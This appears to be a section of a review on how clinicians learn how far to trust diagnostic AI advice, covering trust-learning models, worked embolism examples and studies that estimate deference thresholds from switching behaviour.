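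In the fitted model, a person accumulates evidence for agreeing and for disagreeing with the advice, and answers when either total reaches a limit. The limit was higher for AI advice than for human advice, which van Maanen and colleagues interpret as greater caution. The main findings recurred when they attributed the human advice to expert radiologists. This limit differs from a deference threshold because it is the amount of evidence a person needs before giving any answer. The best-fitting version also let the limit depend on whether the advice was right, which participants could not know in advance, so the estimate may reflect something other than caution. Participants also decided within seconds from a single image and could not order another test.

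## How clinicians learn how far to trust an AI

The deference threshold depends on the AI's accuracy, which was assumed to be known in the calculations so far. A clinician usually has to start with a guess and revise it as cases come in. The previous section used reinforcement learning to compute the best policy, but this section uses it as a hypothesis about how a clinician's estimate of the AI's accuracy changes after each outcome.

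*Adjust for Trust* (2025), which gives medical diagnosis as an example, adds a last stage to the sequential design, in which the user learns whether their final answer and the advice were right and updates their trust. Learning models describe this stage, which is the one most likely to be missing in medicine.

### Two learning rules

The Rescorla–Wagner rule comes from a 1972 theory of Pavlovian conditioning and has the same form as the Q-learning update. If R is the clinician's estimate of the AI's reliability, then after each case

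new R = old R + α × (outcome − old R)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is again the learning rate. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the outcome and what the clinician expected.

Suppose a clinician starts with an estimate of 0.70 and has a learning rate of 0.1 (both values are invented). One correct answer raises the estimate by a tenth of the remaining 0.30, to 0.73. The table continues the example and shows how the deference threshold for the output "no embolism" changes with the estimate. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold equals the estimate.

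| | Estimated reliability, and threshold if the errors are equally bad | Threshold if a missed embolism is four times as bad | Choice at 0.80 if the errors are equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.70 | 0.37 | Override |
| After ten correct answers | 0.90 | 0.68 | Accept |
| After one error | 0.81 | 0.51 | Accept, narrowly |
| After a second error | 0.73 | 0.40 | Override |

In the illustrative case, a clinician who is 80% sure of an embolism would start accepting contrary advice after the AI's fourth correct answer and stop after its second error, even if the AI's real accuracy never changed. If missing an embolism is four times as bad as a false alarm, the same clinician should override that advice throughout, so what the clinician learns about the AI makes no difference to this patient.

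The other common model is a Bayesian count. The clinician counts the AI's successes and failures and estimates its reliability as the share of successes. Their belief is a Beta distribution, a curve over all possible reliabilities whose shape depends on the two counts. A clinician who begins as if they had seen seven successes and three failures also starts with an estimate of 0.70. Ten correct answers raise the estimate to 17/20, or 0.85, and one error then lowers it to 17/21, or 0.81.

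Both clinicians finish at 0.81, but the error lowered the first one's estimate by 0.09 and the second's by only 0.04. A larger starting tally also makes each new answer change the estimate less. If the tally started at 70 successes and 30 failures, ten correct answers would raise the estimate only to 0.73, and the clinician with a threshold of 0.80 would still override the AI.

The two rules differ more over a long period. Under the counting rule, each new case changes the estimate less than the one before, so the estimate settles near the AI's true accuracy. A Rescorla–Wagner estimate keeps fluctuating however many cases the clinician sees. If the AI is right 85% of the time and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate varies around 0.85 with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the clinician whose threshold is 0.80 would accept advice at some times and override the same advice at others.

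That instability is useful if the AI changes. Suppose a software update lowers its accuracy from 85% to 65% after 200 cases. Twenty cases later, the Rescorla–Wagner estimate would average about 0.67, while the count-based estimate would still be near 0.83.

People may also weight successes and failures differently. *Learning to Lie* (2025) adapts a model of trust by Guo and Yang in which each person multiplies the AI's counts of successes and failures by their own sensitivity to each. If an AI is right 85% of the time, a clinician who weights errors twice as heavily as successes would eventually estimate its accuracy at about 0.74. Doubling the learning rate for errors in the Rescorla–Wagner rule gives the same average estimate. With a deference threshold of 0.80, this clinician would usually override the AI even after thousands of cases with perfect feedback.

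### When the truth comes late or never

Both rules require knowing whether the AI was right. But a clinician may never hear what happened to a patient who was sent home, or find out whether a patient treated for a suspected clot had one.

The clinician's choice also affects which errors come to light, and this can make either accepting or overriding the advice look better than it was. In the illustrative case, the AI returned "no embolism" for 29 patients, 12 of whom had one. If the clinician accepts the advice for all 29 and later hears about only half of the missed clots, the AI will appear to have been right in 23 of 29 cases, or 79%, when it was right in 59%. If the clinician overrides the advice and gives all 29 a blood thinner, some of the 17 without a clot will recover from whatever made them breathless, and the clinician may credit the drug.

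### Agreement as a substitute for truth

Without feedback, a clinician can still notice how often the AI agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the expected rate of agreement when there are two possible answers and the errors are independent:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

On a yes-or-no diagnosis, a clinician and an AI agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the clinician is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree in 68% + 3% = 71% of cases. A clinician who treats agreement as proof that the AI is correct will therefore estimate its accuracy at 71%, below their own 80%, and override advice they should accept. Even a perfect AI would agree with this clinician only 80% of the time, so the clinician could never discover by this method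 that the AI was more accurate.

A clinician who knew their own accuracy could correct for this by solving the formula for b:

b = (agreement − (1 − a))/(2a − 1)

With the numbers above, this is 0.51/0.60, or 0.85. But a clinician who is right 80% of the time and believes the figure is 90% would calculate 0.76. So overconfident clinicians tend to undervalue an AI even if they do the arithmetic correctly.

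Shared errors push the estimate the other way, because an AI that makes the same mistakes as the clinician agrees with the clinician when both are wrong. The table keeps the two accuracies at 80% and 85% and changes only how often their errors coincide.

| Both wrong, per 100 patients | Agreement | Share of agreed diagnoses that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (independent errors) | 71% | 4% |
| 9 | 83% | 11% |
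| 12 | 89% | 13% |
| 15 (every AI error shared) | 95% | 16% |

When the clinician and the AI are wrong together in more than 10 of 100 cases, the clinician overvalues the AI. Correlation neglect, the failure to account for this overlap in errors, then distorts the clinician's trust as well as the diagnosis. Without feedback, the clinician counts each shared error as another success for the AI.

Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses can partly remedy this. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people learn more from agreement or disagreement when they are sure of their own answer. Suppose a clinician is right 99% of the time in the clearer half of cases and 61% of the time in the rest, for an average of 80%. An independent AI that is right 85% of the time would agree with the clinician in 84% of the clear cases and 58% of the others. The agreement rate in the clear cases is therefore close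 to the AI's true accuracy. However, this estimate also assumes that the AI is equally accurate on both kinds of case, and it may well do better on the easy ones.

### Experiments on trust without feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea in three experiments with volunteers who were not clinicians. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, judged which held more, and rated their confidence. They then heard the opinion of a virtual adviser with a human face and recorded voice, and gave a final answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71% of the time. Only half the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong.

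The first experiment had 46 participants, and the advisers' errors were independent of the participants' own. Some advisers were right 80% of the time and others 60%. Participants were more influenced by the more accurate advisers, whether or not they received feedback. Those without feedback also tended to rate the more accurate advisers as more trustworthy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

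The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated accuracy from agreement. One adviser was right about 60% of the time but agreed with the participant 80% of the time, because it tended to repeat the participant's mistakes. Another was right 80% of the time but agreed only 60% of the time. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings rose with agreement and showed no effect of accuracy. Both accuracy and agreement affected how much the advisers influenced participants' answers, but agreement mattered more. Even participants with feedback gave extra trust to advisers that agreed with them.

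In the third experiment, the researchers analysed data from 48 participants and made all the advisers equally accurate and equally likely to agree with participants overall. One adviser agreed mostly when the participant was already confident, and another mostly when the participant was unsure. The third adviser's agreement did not depend on confidence. Without feedback, participants trusted the adviser who agreed when they were confident more than the third adviser. With feedback, they gave the highest ratings to the adviser who agreed when they were unsure, who was also the most informative.

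Pescetelli and Yeung compared these results with simulations that learned from feedback, from simple agreement, or from agreement weighted by confidence. In the groups without feedback, the confidence-weighted version predicted participants' final confidence slightly better than simple agreement did. But it wrongly predicted that participants would have the least trust in the adviser who agreed when they were unsure. The experiments support the claim that people use their own confidence to judge advisers, but not this exact formula.

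Lu and Yin found a similar pattern with AI advice in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. Over three randomised experiments, people's reliance on a model depended significantly on how often it agreed with them on tasks where they felt confident.

This method fails if people are confident and wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had undergraduates discuss five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, a large language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it talked participants out of their initial answer to the fifth question.

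| | Model right in all four | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback (123 students) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Without feedback (128 students) | 90% | 88% | 89% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row from the model had no detectable effect on how participants responded to its fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest a reason why this differs from Pescetelli and Yeung's result. Participants felt very sure of their answers to the first four questions, but by design half of those answers were wrong, and the model agreed with exactly half. Participants therefore couldn't use their confidence or the model's agreement to judge how good it was. Clinicians' confidence is probably a better guide, but the practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' survey were too poorly calibrated for us to assume that it works well.

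The students without feedback rated the always-correct model as wrong less often than the other two, yet they followed all three about equally. Clinicians' stated doubts about an AI may likewise have little effect on whether they follow its advice.

### Fitting learning models to advice-taking

Several recent studies have fitted reinforcement-learning models to people who receive advice repeatedly. None was a study of clinicians.

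In *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes* (Pereg, Hertz and colleagues, 2024), 153 participants played a game in which they chose between two cards to win money. A computer-generated "teacher" recommended a card on every trial, but participants saw the recommendation on only 60% of trials. They chose the recommended card 66% of the time when they saw the advice and 48% when they did not. The researchers found support for a model that combines what people learned about the cards, what they learned about the value of following advice, and a fixed bonus for whichever card the teacher recommended.

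Experience does not change that bonus, so in a clinician it would raise the deference threshold by the same amount however many errors the AI had made. The tendency to follow advice was also fairly stable from day to day (correlation about 0.73), so some of the variation between clinicians may have little to do with the AI they use.

Chang (2025), in *The impact of phrasing on advice-taking under gain and loss frames*, used a similar card game in which the adviser was right 60% of the time. In pilot tests, an adviser who was right 70% of the time had led participants to rely on the advice almost exclusively. The models learn separately about the cards and about the adviser, then mix the two:

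probability of a choice = ω × (probability based on advice) + (1 − ω) × (probability based on own experience)

Chang compared how well eight versions of a learning model fit the choices of 38 students. The best-fitting version updated the values of both the chosen and the rejected option, for the cards and for following or ignoring advice. It used separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes of the cards, but a single rate for the advice. In a simpler version that already had separate rates for the cards, adding them for the advice made the fit worse. This counts against the idea that people always learn more from an adviser's errors than from its successes.

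The weight ω also changed with the wording of the advice. Participants gave more weight to "choose this card and you will win" than to "choose that card and you will lose", although the two messages recommended the same action. A model of clinicians based only on the AI's record would miss such effects.

In Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, 30 listeners used music recommenders that predicted their tastes with 80%, 50% or 20% accuracy. After ten songs, they already trusted the more accurate recommenders more. A Rescorla–Wagner model of their expectations suggested that they learned to expect the opposite of what the least accurate recommender predicted. But listeners know at once whether they like a song, so this is close to the best possible case for learning how far to trust a system.

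A model of how clinicians learn to trust an AI also needs a starting level of trust, and people do not start neutral. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) ran seven online experiments with 52 to 113 participants each. People generally judged an artificial agent to be more confident than a human who behaved identically, and changing their beliefs about the agents' ability changed this impression. Jones and colleagues also found high reliance from the first conversation, before the AI had any track record. Where feedback is scarce, a clinician's first guess about an AI's ability may determine their reliance on it for a long time.

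### Separate estimates for different kinds of case

A single estimate misleads a clinician when the AI's accuracy varies, as in the invented example where the AI was right for 92% of patients with clear scans and 57% of those with blurred ones. Separate estimates for clear and blurred scans avoid this problem but take longer to learn. If a fifth of scans are blurred, the clinician sees only ten in the first 50 patients. With a starting estimate of 0.70 and a learning rate of 0.1, their estimate for blurred scans would then average about 0.62, still above the true 0.57. Their estimate for clear scans would have almost reached 0.92. Dividing cases further, by age or by other illnesses, would leave too few in each group to learn from.

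Keeping a separate record for each output creates another problem, because the AI's record then depends on how common the disease is. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients scanned have an embolism, and the AI is right for 85% of patients with an embolism and 85% of those without. It returns "no embolism" for 71 patients and is right about 68 of them, or 96%. It returns "embolism" for 29 and is right about 17, or 59%. These figures are correct for the whole group, but a clinician who strongly suspected an embolism and used 0.96 as the deference threshold would be applying the group's low base rate to a patient it no longer fit. The right threshold is still 0.85, so a clinician who was 90% sure of an embolism would wrongly defer to the AI when it returned "no embolism".

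People can learn how reliable an AI is at different levels of its stated confidence. In Li and Steyvers (2026), *Learning to Trust: How Humans Mentally Recalibrate AI Confidence Signals*, 200 online participants judged across 50 trials whether an AI was right about which colour of moving dots was more common. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the AI's stated confidence could help. Participants learned the outcome immediately after each trial.

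Li and Steyvers modelled the perceived chance v that the AI was right, given its stated confidence c, as

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

The number b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to the AI's confidence. A Rescorla–Wagner rule updates both after every trial, with separate learning rates for the AI's successes and errors. The model matched 75% of participants' choices, though Li and Steyvers did not compare it with rival models.

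When the AI was overconfident, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. According to the model's average estimates, participants initially treated a stated confidence of 60% as about a 71% chance that the AI was right, and by the end as about a 32% chance. When high confidence signalled a wrong answer, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions. Clinicians who get prompt feedback could probably learn to discount an overconfident AI, but they may struggle with one whose confidence is misleading in a less obvious way.

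### Early and late errors

The learning rules make different predictions about when an AI error reduces trust the most. In the worked example, an error after ten correct answers leaves a Rescorla–Wagner estimate of 0.81. If the error comes first, the estimate is 0.87, because the ten correct answers that follow reduce its effect. The Bayesian count gives 0.81 in either order.

An early error can still do lasting harm if it stops the clinician from consulting the AI. Suppose a clinician is usually at least 65% sure of their own diagnosis. An error on the first case lowers their estimate of the AI's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.63, so its advice would rarely change their mind. If they stop consulting it, they will never see the correct answers that would restore their trust. The same error after ten correct answers leaves the estimate at 0.81, high enough for the clinician to keep using the AI and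 learning about it.

A late error carries a more immediate risk because the clinician is more likely to accept it. Jones and colleagues tested this in a third experiment with 420 undergraduates. The fifth question was the one each student had already answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer to it. Among students who had received feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer if the model had been right on the previous four questions, compared with 21% if it had been wrong on all four. When the model gave only a bare answer without conversation, the figures were 25% and 6%. An image classifier's output is closer to a bare answer, so its late errors may be less persuasive than a chatbot's.

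This experiment varied the whole record before the error, so it cannot show whether one early mistake reduces trust more than one late one. The mammography study covered in the next sections began with correct advice and has the same limitation. A direct test would give two groups of clinicians the same cases and the same number of AI errors, changing only their order.

The surprise of an error may matter as much as its timing. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, the learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after correct answers when the AI was overconfident. When it was underconfident, the rates were 0.14 and 0.51. People learned most from outcomes that contradicted the AI's stated confidence, so a wrong diagnosis may reduce trust much more when made with high confidence than when made with low confidence.

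## Estimating deference thresholds from clinicians' choices

The models so far predict where a clinician's deference threshold should be and how experience might move it. To estimate the actual threshold, researchers can run a sequential experiment, recording the clinician's confidence before the AI advice and the final diagnosis after it. Using only the cases where the AI disagreed with the clinician's initial diagnosis, they then fit a curve relating that confidence to the probability of switching to the AI's diagnosis. The threshold is the confidence at which this probability is one half.

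### From switch rates to a threshold

A logistic curve suits this purpose because it always stays between 0 and 1:

log(s/(1 − s)) = k(t − p)

Here s is the probability of switching to the AI's diagnosis, p is the clinician's confidence in their own diagnosis, and t is the threshold. k describes how sharply the probability of switching falls around the threshold. When p equals t, the right-hand side is zero, so s is one half.

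The table gives invented switch rates for a clinician using an AI that is right 85% of the time. If the two errors are equally bad, the optimal threshold is 0.85.

| Own confidence | Switch rate | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 84% | Switch |
| 0.7 | 66% | Switch |
| 0.8 | 42% | Switch |
| 0.9 | 21% | Keep own diagnosis |

The best-fitting curve has a threshold of about 0.77 and a k of about 10, so each extra 0.1 of confidence divides the odds of switching by about 2.7. A clinician who followed a fixed threshold exactly would always switch below it and never above it. This clinician is much less consistent, perhaps because their sense of their own confidence is noisy or their threshold varies from case to case.

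Pooling clinicians can produce the same gradual curve even if each of them is perfectly consistent. Suppose 100 clinicians have sharp thresholds: 16 below 0.6, 18 between 0.6 and 0.7, 24 between 0.7 and 0.8, 21 between 0.8 and 0.9, and 21 above 0.9. Together they would produce exactly the switch rates in the table, although fewer than a quarter of them have a threshold near 0.77. Researchers therefore need a separate estimate for each clinician.

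Estimating one clinician's threshold precisely takes many cases. With 100 disagreements spread evenly over the four confidence levels, the 95% confidence interval for the threshold would run from about 0.72 to 0.81, which excludes the optimum of 0.85. With 20 disagreements, it would run from about 0.67 to 0.87, which includes the optimum. A clinician who is right 80% of the time disagrees with this AI in 29% of cases if their errors are independent, so 100 disagreements would take about 345 cases. A hierarchical model reduces the number of cases needed from each clinician by estimating all the clinicians together and pulling each uncertain estimate towards the group average.

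Researchers should also ask for the final diagnosis directly rather than infer it from a final probability. In an experiment that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. In the original analysis, participants' stated probabilities did not map uniformly onto their yes-or-no predictions. There was also no clear difference in accuracy between people who made a prediction before seeing the AI's and people who saw the AI's prediction from the start. This is some reassurance that asking for a first opinion does not greatly change performance.

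### What the gap from the optimum means

If the clinician in the example is well calibrated and considers both errors equally bad, a threshold of 0.77 indicates underreliance. At a confidence of 0.80 they should always switch, yet they keep their own diagnosis 58% of the time.

The estimate alone does not show why the clinician's threshold is 0.77. The clinician may be underrating the AI, since 0.77 would be the right threshold if its accuracy were 77%. Or they may know that its accuracy is 85% but consider a missed embolism about 1.7 times as bad as needless treatment, in which case 0.77 would be the right threshold for the output "no embolism".

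Disagreements in the opposite direction can distinguish these explanations. When the clinician doubts that the patient has an embolism and the AI diagnoses one, a clinician who underrates the AI should again defer below 0.77. A clinician who is more worried about missing an embolism should defer below about 0.91. Researchers who pool the two kinds of disagreement will lose this information.

If the clinician is overconfident, the gap is larger than it appears. Suppose they are right only 60% of the time when they state 0.70 confidence, 67% at 0.80 and 75% at 0.90. At their threshold of 0.77, they are right about 65% of the time. On the same pattern, they would have to state 0.97 confidence before they were right 85% of the time. The gap in stated confidence is therefore 0.20 instead of 0.08, and the clinician should switch at all four confidence levels in the table. A colleague with the same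 overconfidence and a threshold of exactly 0.85 would appear to follow the optimal rule but would rely on the AI far too little.

Underconfidence has the opposite effect. If a clinician is right 85% of the time when they state a confidence of 0.77, their threshold is already correct.

Researchers can correct for this by comparing the clinician's first diagnoses with the truth, but they must use every case, because disagreements contain a disproportionate share of the clinician's errors. In the embolism example, a perfectly calibrated clinician who states 0.80 confidence is right in only 41% of the cases where the AI contradicts them. A researcher who looked only at those cases would wrongly conclude that the clinician was overconfident.

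The correction also affects which remedy to choose. An overconfident clinician may already know how accurate the AI is, so restating its accuracy would not help, but feedback on the clinician's own diagnoses might.

### Confidence and switching in a reasoning task

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, collected most of the data this procedure needs. In each visual puzzle, their 27 participants chose the missing panel of a pattern from eight options, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The researchers told them the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

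In 206 disagreements, participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. Each extra point of confidence reduced the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 42%. If the log-odds fell steadily between these two rates, participants would adopt the AI's answer half the time at a confidence of about 3.9 on the five-point scale.

That figure is not a deference threshold in the sense used here, because a rating of 4 out of 5 is not a probability and cannot be compared with the AI's accuracy. The participants also seem to have been overconfident, since they solved only 37.0% of the puzzles unaided but rated their confidence at 3.66 out of 5 on average. Their reluctance to switch when confident may therefore have led them to miss correct answers, and Cohen and colleagues caution that the link between confidence and switching does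 not show that participants relied on the AI appropriately.

The participants were master's students with backgrounds in science and technology, and nothing indicates that any were clinicians. Cohen and colleagues chose this analysis after collecting the data. Each participant contributed at most eight disagreements, too few to estimate a useful threshold for each person.

### Other ways to measure the effect of advice

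A switching curve is only one way to describe how people use advice. The alternatives need different data and answer different questions.

| Method | Data needed | What it estimates | What it can leave unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching curve | Own confidence and final diagnosis | The deference threshold and how consistently the clinician follows it | Why the threshold is where it is |
| Weight of advice | Numerical estimates before and after the advice | How far the person moved towards the advice | Whether the diagnosis changed |
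| Activation–integration model | The same | Whether the person responded at all, and how much | The confidence at which the diagnosis changes |
| Latent-reliance model | Final diagnoses with AI, and comparable ones without | The probability of switching when nobody recorded a first opinion | Whether the AI changed how the person read the case |
| Drift-diffusion model | Choices and response times | Strength of evidence, caution and initial leaning | Decisions interrupted by new tests or other work |

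Psychologists who study advice often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. If the clinician in the embolism case lowers their estimate from 0.80 to 0.45 after an AI gives a probability of 0.10, the weight is 0.35/0.70, or 0.5. A clinician who starts at 0.95 and gives the same advice the same weight ends at about 0.53. The first clinician now thinks an embolism is less likely than not, while the second keeps the diagnosis.

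The weight varies even when a clinician updates ideally, by Bayes' rule. In the earlier example with a 20% base rate, the clinician's estimate moved from 0.80 to 0.64 when the AI's stated probability was 10%, and to 0.25 when it was 2%, giving weights of 0.23 and 0.71. A researcher who saw only the weights might conclude that the clinician trusted the AI more the second time, although the clinician applied the same rule both times. The measure also becomes unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice, because the denominator is then close to zero.

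### Deciding whether to respond, and by how much

An average weight of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved 30% of the way towards the advice, or that 30% of people adopted it and the rest ignored it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) separates these possibilities with a two-stage model. A person first decides whether to respond to the advice (activation), then how much to change their answer (integration).

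The researchers first ran four experiments with 436 US participants, who judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a text was sarcastic, or a person's income bracket. Participants answered on a slider between two labels, saw advice and answered again. Half believed the advice came from an AI and half believed it came from people, though the advice was generated the same way for both groups. The researchers counted a participant as activated if they moved the slider by more than 3.5% of its width.

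If q is the probability of activation, the two stages are

log(q/(1 − q)) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + person + task

change in certainty = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + person + task + noise

The x terms are measured factors such as confidence, and the "person" and "task" terms account for differences in how readily participants respond and how hard the questions are. A positive change means greater certainty in the first answer. The table gives the main coefficients for these participants and for 37 dermatologists tested separately.

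| Factor | Activation: lay participants | Activation: dermatologists | Integration: lay participants | Integration: dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in first answer | −0.584 | −0.531 | −0.212 | −0.201 |
| Confidence of the advice | 0.218 | 0.260 | 0.025 | No clear effect |
| Advice agrees with first answer | −1.555 | −0.615 | 0.661 | 0.271 |
| Belief that this source is the better one | 0.244 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
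| Clinical experience | Not applicable | −0.845 | Not applicable | No clear effect |

Among lay participants, a one-standard-deviation increase in confidence multiplied the odds of responding to the advice by 0.56. In three of the tasks, participants were about six percentage points more likely to respond to AI advice than to human advice. In the sarcasm task, where most thought people would do better than AI, they were more likely to respond to human advice. Among participants who changed their answer, Vodrahalli and colleagues found no significant difference between how AI advice and human advice were used.

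The dermatologists decided whether to biopsy skin lesions based on images, with advice that was right 83.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from about 68% to 74%, whichever source they believed the advice came from. They changed their answer in only about 30% of cases, and more experienced dermatologists were less likely to change theirs. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe the effect of prior beliefs as consistent with the results for laypeople, but the dermatologists' activation coefficient had the opposite sign, at −0.283 with a margin of 0.427. The data do not settle whether beliefs about AI affect clinicians in the same way as laypeople.

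Activation includes changes in confidence that do not switch the decision. A dermatologist who goes from 80% to 70% sure that a lesion needs a biopsy after the AI advises against one has responded to the advice but still overridden it. The 30% also includes cases in which the advice agreed with the first answer. To estimate a deference threshold from such data, researchers would have to select only the cases of disagreement and count an answer as deference only if it crossed the midpoint of the slider.

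### When the advice appears with the case

A concurrent design leaves no first opinion on record, so researchers cannot observe a switch. A latent-reliance model estimates the missing opinion from cases in which people worked without AI. It begins with a formula from educational testing for the probability θ that a person is right unaided:

log(θ/(1 − θ)) = discrimination × ability − difficulty

Ability belongs to the person. Difficulty and discrimination belong to the case, and discrimination is how well the case separates able people from less able ones. If α is the probability of switching after a disagreement and there are two possible diagnoses, then

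P(final diagnosis right, when the AI is right) = θ + (1 − θ)α

P(final diagnosis right, when the AI is wrong) = θ(1 − α)

Suppose a clinician would be right in 70% of cases unaided and switches to the AI's diagnosis in 60% of disagreements. The clinician will then be right in 88% of cases where the AI is right and 28% of cases where it is wrong. Their final diagnosis therefore matches the AI's in 88% of the first group and 72% of the second, although the switch rate is 60% in both. The switch rate can be calculated from the two accuracies.

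The full model also estimates the confidence the person would have reported without AI, so α can differ between low, medium and high confidence. Researchers tested it with online volunteers who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. The estimated policies for people who saw the advice from the start resembled the switching observed in a separate group who answered before seeing it. Both groups switched most when their own confidence was low and the AI's was high, and they relied more on the more accurate AIs. But the volunteers learned the right answer after every photograph, and clinicians seldom get such feedback after every case.

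The method assumes that clinicians still form the opinion they would have formed alone. If seeing the AI's "no embolism" changes how a clinician reads the scan from the start, the model counts the result as switching, even though the clinician never held a different diagnosis. The method also requires comparable cases read without AI, which a hospital that runs the software on every scan may not have.

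### What response times add

A drift-diffusion model resembles the evidence-gathering model that van Maanen and colleagues fitted to choices about X-rays, but it keeps a single running total of noisy evidence until that total reaches one of two limits. For a clinician who disagrees with an AI, the upper limit could stand for switching and the lower one for keeping their own diagnosis. Over a short time dt, the evidence x changes by

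dx = v dt + noise

The drift rate v is the average speed and direction of the evidence. The boundary separation a is the distance between the limits and represents caution; a is unrelated to the AI's accuracy here. The starting point z represents an initial leaning, and the non-decision time covers processes such as reading the screen and pressing a key.

If the clinician starts midway between the limits and the noise has a standard scale, the probability of switching is

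1/(1 + e^(−av))

From choices alone, we can therefore estimate only the product of a and v. A clinician with a drift rate of 0.5 and a separation of 2 switches 73% of the time, as does one with a drift rate of 1 and a separation of 1. But the first clinician, who is more cautious, takes four times as long on average, excluding non-decision time, so we can use response times to distinguish them.

To estimate a deference threshold, researchers could let the drift rate towards accepting the AI's advice fall as clinicians' confidence in their own diagnosis rises. For a clinician with no initial leaning, the threshold is the confidence at which the drift rate reaches zero. An initial leaning towards their own diagnosis would lower the threshold, even if they weighed the evidence in the same way.

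Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, fitted a model of this kind to 102 psychology and nursing undergraduates in Colombia. The students read 30 scenarios and used a slider to show whether they would rather consult an AI or a person. The drift rate had a group average plus an adjustment for each student and each scenario:

v = average + student + scenario + noise

The average drift rate was −1.26 for factual questions and 0.70 for social ones, where negative values meant evidence in favour of the AI. The starting point was close to neutral for both. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas conclude that the students' preferences came mainly from how they processed each scenario rather than from a fixed leaning towards AI or people.

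They also report an average correlation of 0.736 between the drift rates and the slider positions, but this support is weakened because they estimated the drift rates from choices made with the same slider. The AI was always on the left of the screen, so a preference for one side could also have affected the results. More importantly for diagnosis, the students chose whom to consult and never received advice that they could accept or override.

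The X-ray experiment by van Maanen and colleagues was closer to the clinical task, but its participants answered within seconds. A hospital diagnosis can include a phone call, a wait for a blood result and an interruption by another patient, so a response time that includes these delays would be a poor measure of caution.

### Relying the wrong amount, or on the wrong advice

A clinician can lose accuracy by switching too often or too rarely, or by switching in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues use their perfectly rational decision-maker to measure the two losses separately. They define four quantities:

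- R₀, the baseline, is the result of always following whichever of the AI and the person is better on average.
- R, the benchmark, is the result of making the best possible choice between them in each case.
- Rₘ is the result of following the AI as often as the person did, but in the cases where it had the greatest advantage.
- B is the person's actual result.

The difference R − R₀ is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. Guo and colleagues express both losses as a share of it:

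reliance loss = (R − Rₘ)/(R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B)/(R − R₀)

Suppose the invented clinician with a threshold of 0.77 disagrees with the AI 25 times at each of the four confidence levels, is well calibrated and makes errors independently of the AI. For simplicity, the rational decision-maker knows only the clinician's confidence and the AI's accuracy.

| Rule | Right diagnoses in 100 disagreements |
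|---|---|
| Always keep own diagnosis | 38.2 |
| Always adopt the AI's diagnosis (R₀) | 61.8 |
| Switch whenever confidence is below 0.85 (R) | 67.5 |
| Switch as often as the clinician did, but in the best cases (Rₘ) | 63.7 |
| The clinician's actual choices (B) | 57.9 |

The clinician falls 9.6 diagnoses short of the benchmark. Switching too rarely accounts for about 3.8 of these (0.66 of the possible gain), and switching in the wrong cases for about 5.8 (1.02 of the possible gain). The clinician would have done better by always following the AI.

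Moving the threshold to 0.85 without making the clinician more consistent would raise the score from 57.9 to 60.7, but following the existing threshold of 0.77 exactly would raise it to 63.2. Someone who looked only at the estimated threshold would have prioritized moving it. Researchers should therefore report both the threshold and how sharply switching changes around it.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission test questions with AI help. Participants followed the AI more than they should have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Their performance suffered mainly because they followed it on the wrong questions. The original researchers had suggested that explanations failed to help because they led people to rely too much on the AI. According to the new analysis, explanations would be more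 useful if they helped people recognise which of the AI's answers were likely to be wrong.

The benchmark can also show that an experiment is unsuitable for testing whether people are good at combining their own judgement with an AI's. In a study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even choosing perfectly between their answers would barely have improved on always following the AI.

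The main difficulty is estimating R. If every patient is different, researchers who look for the best choice in each recorded case will select whichever diagnosis proved correct, which sets the benchmark impossibly high. Guo and colleagues get a more cautious estimate by grouping similar cases, finding the best choice for each group and testing those choices on data they had set aside. Their conclusions held under both methods.

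### Checking whether the estimates can be trusted

A curve that fits the data may still have meaningless parameters. One check is parameter recovery, in which researchers simulate clinicians with known thresholds, fit the model to the simulated choices and see whether the fit recovers those thresholds. Before recruiting anyone, researchers can use this to find out how many disagreements they need. It also shows which parameters they cannot estimate separately, however much data they collect. For example, if they simulate only the output "no embolism", they cannot recover both the clinician's belief about the AI's accuracy and the relative harm the clinician assigns to a missed embolism, because different pairs of values produce the same curve.

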